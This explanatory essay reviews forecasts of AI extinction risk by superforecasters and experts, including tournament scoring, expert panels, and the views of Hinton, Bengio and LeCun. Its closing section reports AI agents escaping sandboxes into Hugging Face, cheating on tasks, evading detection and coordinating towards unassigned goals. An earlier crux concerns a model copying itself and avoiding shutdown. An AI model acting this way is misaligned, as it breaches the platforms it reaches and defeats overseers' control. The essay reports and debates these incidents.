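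Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors suggest a psychological explanation. Forecasters who will soon see the result have a reason to look for evidence against their own view. That reason weakens when the date is further away, and people may then look mainly for support. The researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the believers were right, since someone who expects the danger around 2050 has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024. Motivated reasoning could equally keep a sceptic's forecast low, and it would be harder to notice there because a number near zero can't become much more extreme.

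### Intersubjective accuracy

Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting what other people will forecast. The tournament rewarded it with a form of reciprocal scoring, a method in which two teams predict each other's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that this should encourage honest effort, because a person who expects the other team to research a question carefully can best predict that team's median by researching it carefully too.

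The paper illustrates how this could fail with an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each agreement is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. But if the three know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, 500 million is the only sensible reply.

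When Karger, Monrad and their co-authors tried the method on questions that did resolve, it produced more accurate forecasts than a control group that was not rewarded for accuracy.

The question of extinction by AI does not meet the second condition in the example, because the specialists and the superforecasters worked on it for months and still disagreed. A related problem arises when only one side has a piece of knowledge. The paper gives the example of an article in a language few people read. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use what it says. This helps with facts, which convince people once they hear them, but a specialist would still lose points by relying on an argument that the other team had read and rejected.

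The tournament avoided part of this difficulty by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions, whatever they themselves believed about extinction. For example, someone who predicted medians for extinction by AI of 1% among superforecasters and 5% among experts would have scored better than someone who predicted 10% and 20%, because the real medians were 0.38% and 3%.

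In both groups, the participants who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of the AI specialists had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists. That would put the best-scoring specialists below the median superforecaster, but there were only five of them.

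These results favour the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting the future. In the summary, Hadshar mentions some evidence of this link for short-range questions, but none for questions about 2100. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored higher just because they know one another's opinions.

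The score may also penalise high estimates for a reason unrelated to judgement. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at zero and expects everyone to agree will miss the two medians by 0.38 and 3 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 30% and expects the same will miss by about 30 and 27 points. If the score uses the distance in percentage points, as the 2021 paper proposed, the second person does far worse although both have made the same mistake. Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This error would have lowered their scores just as much if AI were in fact as dangerous as they feared, because it was an error about what other people believed.

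### Looking for a question that would change minds

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023, which produced the estimates of 20% and 0.12%. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two AI specialists. The other eleven were worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended these specialists.

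This time the participants spent eight weeks on a single subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

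According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have closed the gap when 50 to 100 hours did not. Nobody has tested this, and the worried group spent well under half as long on the project as the sceptics did.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk from AI by 2100. They judged each question by how far its answer would move their estimates. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the project's data, Eve puts the risk at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so the question is not a useful crux for her.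 A good crux for a worried participant might be an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would fall from 25% to 6.2%, and if it didn't, their estimate would rise to 29.7%.

One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for several more years without one.

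The institute calculated that the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Such an average can combine very different outcomes. Suppose a worried participant at 25% thinks the finding is as likely as not, and would move to 32% with it and 18% without it. A sceptic at 0.1% would move to 1% with the finding and stay at about 0.1% without it. If the finding never comes, the gap between them shrinks from about 25 points to 18. If it does come, both become more worried and the gap grows to 31.

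Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. For the worried group, they were about research on making AI do what people intend, and the chance of a war between major powers, which could drive governments to rush AI development. For the sceptics, they were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that would sway one group would therefore often not sway the other. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term effects on the economy, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

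Both groups also said they would change their estimates a good deal if their own peers did. This may be conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, members of a group partly rely on one another, so eleven similar estimates are weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

### Different starting points

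Since events before 2030 explained so little of the disagreement, the institute looked for deeper differences. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived every earlier technology. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that humans drove to extinction on most continents.

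Both sides used a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but they disagreed about which cases are similar. An AI system resembles earlier technologies in that people design it and can sell, regulate or ban it. If it becomes better than people at planning, it also resembles a more intelligent species. Superforecasters are good at starting from a base rate and adjusting it, but their record on elections and prices is little help in choosing between these comparisons.

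The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. The worried participants would rely on an argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that people can learn much about the future from such arguments and wanted demonstrations. The sceptics had good reason to be cautious, because a long argument can fail at any step. But the same caution counts against any warning about something that hasn't happened yet, and some disasters can't be demonstrated beforehand.

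The two groups disagreed much less about the longer run. The institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the question from extinction to include the death of half of humanity or a collapse in human well-being. The worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

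Both changes to the question matter. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about two percentage points would fall before 2100, almost 20 times their estimate of 0.12%. So they must expect most of the danger to come after 2100, most of the bad outcomes to stop short of extinction or permanent collapse, or both. For some people, part of the dispute is about what counts as a catastrophe. One reader of the institute's summary, for example, shared the worried group's view of the general danger but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

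### Whom to believe

Superforecasters have the better claim to good general judgement, because they have shown it on questions with known answers. They may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists who spend their careers among people with the same fears. But the questions on which they built their record mostly concerned politics and economics over a year or two. Karger adds that most of the evidence on forecasting comes from events with a probability between 20% and 80%, so it can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those results don't settle which group to prefer.

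It is unclear how close the tournament's AI specialists were to AI research. This matters because the argument for trusting them is that AI is changing too fast for habits learned on ordinary politics, and that only people close to the research can see where it is going. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but his account suggests that "AI specialist" often meant someone who had published on the risks of AI, who may have a good deal of safety expertise but little technical expertise. If so, the superforecasters' lack of technical knowledge is a weaker reason to prefer the specialists' forecasts, though many superforecasters lacked safety expertise as well.

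Self-selection may account for some of the specialists' worry. In the 2023 project, members of the worried group came through a network that already took the risk seriously. But specialists who believed in a danger before they studied it can still be right about it.

The superforecasters were a selected group too. When Karger was recruiting them, three told him that they thought the experts were wrong and would rather spend their time on something else. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed specialists may also have stayed away, because they wanted to spend those 50 hours reducing the risk. If both happened, a complete sample might have shown an even wider gap between the two groups.

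Karger advises against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Both estimates could be too high if people in general can't think in tiny probabilities, or too low if neither group has imagined how AI will actually develop.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, far above either group. He saw a reason to defer to them, since he wished that people who reject expert advice on vaccines would defer to experts. But McCluskey's description of the debates made him less inclined to, because he had heard the sceptics' arguments before and thought them poor. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, joking that the participants had also refused to defer to each other.

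For a practical decision, Karger suggests trying both groups' forecasts to see whether the answer changes. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress is good for the world, given that it may also bring dangerous technologies, his results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. The choice of where to put extra effort depended less on the group. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, and both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

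## 2025 and 2026: the forecasts come due

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first scores from its 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered subjects such as AI test results, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

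Both groups did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that then didn't happen. Anyone who expects something unusual will score poorly on questions like these, so the overall scores are weak evidence about who can foresee a sudden change.

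### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

AI was the main area where something unusual did happen. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a set of questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
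|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

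In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Two fields are too few to show whether the AI result reflects real insight into AI or a general enthusiasm among specialists for their own field, which happened to suit AI between 2022 and 2025.

### How far one result should move trust

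Both groups forecast the Olympiad question very poorly. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84.

The specialists had considered the result 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, times as likely as the superforecasters had, though the two scores look similar. This number is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the reader multiplies the earlier odds by it. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3.7 to 1, so the reader's trust should move from 50% for each group to about 79% for the specialists and 21% for the superforecasters.

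The four AI questions together provide little more evidence than one would, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind every result. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all four depending on whether they foresaw that improvement. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would raise trust in the specialists above 98%, but this wrongly treats the questions as independent tests.

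A reader who trusts both groups equally can average their median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, to get 1.7%. Giving the 3% forecast a weight of 79% and the 0.38% forecast a weight of 21% raises the average to about 2.5%.

Even that small change is too large, because the groups disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do once it arrived. The Olympiad question tested whether people could predict how good AI would be at mathematics, and predicting that correctly doesn't show that someone can predict how much harm AI will cause.

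Suppose there is a 20% chance that the group that is better at forecasting capability is also better at forecasting extinction, and otherwise the two skills are unrelated. Trust in the specialists on extinction then rises only to about 56% (0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 50%), and the averaged estimate rises from 1.7% to 1.8%. The 20% is invented, but participants' accuracy in the tournament hardly correlated with their estimates of long-run risk, so there is no reason in the results to choose a much higher figure.

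The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so it couldn't show how opinions changed afterwards. In June 2025 the institute began surveying a fixed group of people about once a month, with new questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group and the survey methods. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

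The organisers wanted to recruit experts a government would be likely to consult. Half the computer scientists have more than 7,100 citations, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for the median superforecaster.

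On yes-or-no questions, panellists give a probability. For quantities, they usually give three numbers that they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For example, the median expert's middle forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the lowest was 9%. Where possible, the institute settles questions with published data. If no data exist, it will ask the panel on the closing date for its best estimate of the true value.

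Of the roughly 4,000 people the organisers wanted to take part, 280 (7%) completed a survey. (Other members joined on a colleague's recommendation.) Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of those who answered, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the target group and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the overall results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct the results if the laboratory employees who didn't respond know things that those who did respond don't.

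In the first three waves, the four kinds of expert differed only slightly in their forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. People who build AI systems and people who study labour markets expected much the same progress. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so there was plenty of disagreement that differences in expertise could have explained. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

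### A misleading 23%

In the best-known result of the first wave, experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so the result seemed to show how many experts disagreed with them.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, not how likely rapid progress was. An expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best answer would then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

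Probably few people did this calculation in the middle of a survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The results therefore mix answers to two different questions. The institute corrected the wording of its report and noted that its main findings also rested on other evidence. It had chosen the indirect question because a panel's votes can be counted, while nobody can objectively score a vague scenario. As a result, it no longer knew what its experts believed about the thing most readers cared about.

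A reader of titotal's post raised another doubt about the survey. Its least ambitious scenario, "slow", still has household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, so anyone who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view.

### Timelines and impact after nine months

In April and May 2026, the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be in 2040. Answers were on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. By contrast, four months of argument in 2022 had hardly changed anyone's view of extinction. The superforecasters may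 have changed their minds because of new AI systems, but importance is also a less contentious subject than extinction.

Individual forecasts moved more than these averages show. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

The eighth wave also included questions about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

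Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and would reach an even chance only in the late 2050s, though headlines can easily turn these answers into an even chance by 2050. The definition seems easier to meet than the one in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which covered every task, including physical ones, yet that survey produced an earlier date, 2042. Experts' dates still depend heavily on who is asked and how.

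### Missed within weeks

Several of the panel's short-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. In the fourth wave of the survey, in late 2025, panelists predicted how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

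A reader of that report noted that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total solved by AI by only two. The jump is therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but the experts had still expected it to take five years.

The same thing happened with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks an AI can complete. At the start of the eighth wave, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

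The experts had also given a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes less than one and a half doublings, so even at one doubling a year, it would happen in the autumn of 2027. The median date among superforecasters was 2028, which looks more accurate, and the median among the public was 2037.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, a much harder task than a benchmark. These problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, followed in November 2026.

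If the proof counts from that date, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Whether it counts depends on the exact terms. A panellist pointed out that AI had to contribute something people probably couldn't have produced without it. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, which makes it easier to accept that the proof meets this condition.

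Some panellists also considered the prize's rules. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, so it couldn't award one for this proof before November 2028. If the question required an award, the answer for 2027 would be no, and the 10% forecast would score an excellent 0.01. The answer for 2030 would still be open, because the only award so far came more than seven years after publication. But the question asked about solving a problem, not winning the prize, so the reading that produces the poor scores is more natural.

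The median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030 are close to what history alone would have suggested. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a 9% chance of another solution between the survey and the end of 2027, and 19% by the end of 2030. Few panellists may have calculated it like this, but their medians allowed for almost no speed-up from AI. Those who gave low numbers often mentioned this slow history. Others argued that language models only match patterns and would need an entirely new design to have deep mathematical ideas.

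Panellists who gave high numbers pointed to AI's medals at the Olympiad and its progress on research-level mathematics tests. Many also cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, which others later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. They were right that AI would help solve one soon, though not necessarily about which one.

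Superforecasters, the public and experts of every kind gave similar forecasts, so this result can't show which kind of expertise is best. But individual experts differed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the result favours the first group over the second by a likelihood ratio of at least 5. As with the Olympiad, though, this is only one event.

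### Accurate members of the public

The institute had accuracy scores from earlier forecasting studies for some of the public panellists. Murphy and colleagues checked whether those with better scores expected more AI progress or less. The relationships were weak. The strongest correlation was 0.27, so accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in their answers.

More accurate people expected somewhat more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. Less accurate people expected faster progress on the Millennium problems, new drugs, self-driving taxis and electricity use. People with a good general record were therefore slightly further from the truth on the Millennium question.

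This may not mean the less accurate group understood something about AI. People who answer carelessly tend to give numbers near the middle of the scale. When the sensible-looking answer is 10%, careless answers will be too high on average, but they will look accurate if the event happens. Anyone who judged these people to be gifted forecasters in 2026 would probably be disappointed by their next predictions.

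### Danger under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same definition used in the 2022 tournament. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

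These answers show how a mistake about capability can carry over into an estimate of danger. Someone who accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and ignores anything between slow and rapid would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the surprises of 2025 and 2026 led them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 40%, their estimate would rise to 5.2%, even if they trusted the same people and thought each kind of future was as dangerous as before. The panel's record so far cannot test the 2% and 10% figures themselves.

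Superforecasters gave smaller disasters a higher probability than experts did. They put the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In 2022 superforecasters had put the chance of extinction much lower than specialists did, so the two groups probably disagreed more about how far a disaster would spread than about whether AI could do serious harm.

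In this wave, experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question remains open.

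The tenth wave, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between the two scenarios. Most of these questions will not resolve for decades.

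### Virologists and programmers

Specialists have also made forecasts on narrower subjects in their own fields. In a biosecurity study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, among other questions, when AI would match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030. When the institute tested this with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best human teams.

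The median expert in the same group put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% once AI had this ability. The experts had not realised that AI already had it, so by their own reasoning their estimate should already have been 1.5%. They also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA, together with safeguards on AI models, could bring the risk down to 0.4%. Their error about the date was easy to detect, but the fivefold increase may be right or badly wrong, and a few years without such an epidemic would not settle which.

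In a randomised trial that METR published the same month, the experts overestimated AI instead. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for years, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. The programmers actually took 19% longer with AI, though with so few people the true slowdown could have been between about 2% and 39%.

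After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They had used the tools for many hours but had never seen how long the same task would have taken without them. Kahneman and Klein warned about this kind of misleading experience. Knowing how the models worked did not protect the machine-learning experts either.

METR's later findings suggest that the trial's result may apply only to early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. However, many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it, so METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates. The experts' forecast was badly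 wrong for early 2025, but it may have been closer to right for the newer tools.

### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

In most of these errors, forecasters either underestimated how quickly AI would improve on well-defined problems in virology, programming and mathematics, or overestimated progress that depended on building equipment, cutting costs or changing how people work, as with hydrogen, carbon capture and the programmers in METR's trial. One company can raise the best score on a test by training a better model, but cheap hydrogen requires thousands of firms to build and buy things, and a programmer may need months to learn when an AI tool is worth using.

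The pattern rests on few cases, and the AI results are not independent, because the same few generations of models produced nearly all of them. They are closer to one large surprise than to many separate ones. Most of the forecasts about work, growth and health have not yet resolved, and they may turn out to be about right even though the same people underestimated the models.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar split in the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher worried about AI who in 2021 published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks people like Kokotajlo did well by extending steady trends in computing even when the conclusions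 sounded like science fiction, and that politics offers no such trends. Kokotajlo's scenario is famous partly because so much of it came true, so it can't show how well worried researchers forecast in general. But if Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities will become less useful as AI's effects depend more on governments and the economy.

A catastrophe would depend both on what AI systems can do and on how people respond to them. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities, which would make their estimates of danger too low. They have also predicted people's responses poorly, but those errors could make the estimates either too high or too low, since companies might be slow to give AI control of important systems and governments might be slow to make it safe.

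The specialists' lead on AI progress has not lasted either. In 2022 their forecasts were clearly closer to the truth than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters knew less about AI at the start but changed their minds more, and by the spring of 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did and artificial general intelligence to arrive three years earlier.

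## 2023 to 2026: which experts worry, and whether knowledge explains it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Bengio is the world's most cited researcher, according to HotNews' *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*. The three disagree about how dangerous AI is, which suggests that technical expertise alone doesn't settle the question. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed in 2023, while LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

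### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He is worried mainly because people have never made anything that might soon be smarter than they are, so nobody knows what will happen. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he expects AI to be able to design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and cause chaos just by talking to people.

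If the danger were the same every year, 10% to 20% over thirty years would be about 3.5% to 7% per decade, so the newer figure looks like an increase. But if Hinton already expected most of the danger to come early, he may not have changed his mind.

In November 2026, Hinton heard Paul Christiano say at a conference in Toronto that AI might take control within 18 months, and called this terrifying. Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a takeover is about as likely as not if companies build as fast as they can. Some of Hinton's recent alarm therefore comes from trusting Christiano, so their views are not fully independent evidence.

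Hinton wants developers to show an independent body that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with medicines, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026). He does not consider himself a prophet of doom. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that AI could still lead to a wonderful future, but that humanity might have been better off without it.

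In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio recalls playing down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would deal with it in time. He calls this motivated reasoning and says it became too hard to keep up when ChatGPT came out.

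Bengio was a leading expert before ChatGPT and had already heard the arguments. His account fits the psychological finding that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias. But people often misremember why they used to believe something, and ChatGPT was also real evidence of how quickly AI was improving.

By early 2026 Bengio had become much more hopeful. He believed that researchers could build AI without hidden goals, and his non-profit, LawZero, was working on a system meant to understand the world without acting in it as an agent. By September he was warning that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and he called for international rules like those on nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him saying that the extreme case is the destruction of humanity. These views are consistent, because a safe design helps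 only if companies use it.

### LeCun

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He thinks developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so he rules out a superhuman ruler suddenly appearing. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he worries more that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

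The fact that today's systems aren't smart enough is weak evidence about later ones. Rutherford was also right about what physicists could do with the knowledge they had in 1933, but wrong about what they could do later. LeCun's argument that progress will be gradual is stronger, because people would have time to notice and correct problems. But the fields he makes exceptions for matter a great deal. Even if it can't load a dishwasher, an AI system that is very good at software can help break into computers and build better AI.

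LeCun also said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Hinton could agree with much of this, since he is asking for such standards. They may disagree more about whether anyone knows what the standards should contain, since AI developers have no equivalent of past air crashes to learn from.

### Two explanations of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun blames the people who set up the agents' sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the agents did what they had been asked. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes the year's incidents as misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend. He writes that agents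 escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them.

The agents may have got out because the sandbox was badly built, but that doesn't explain why they tried. Investigators can partly settle why by comparing the agents' instructions with the records of what they did. Even then, LeCun could say that better engineering would prevent the next incident, and Bengio could say that engineers will be less able to contain more capable agents.

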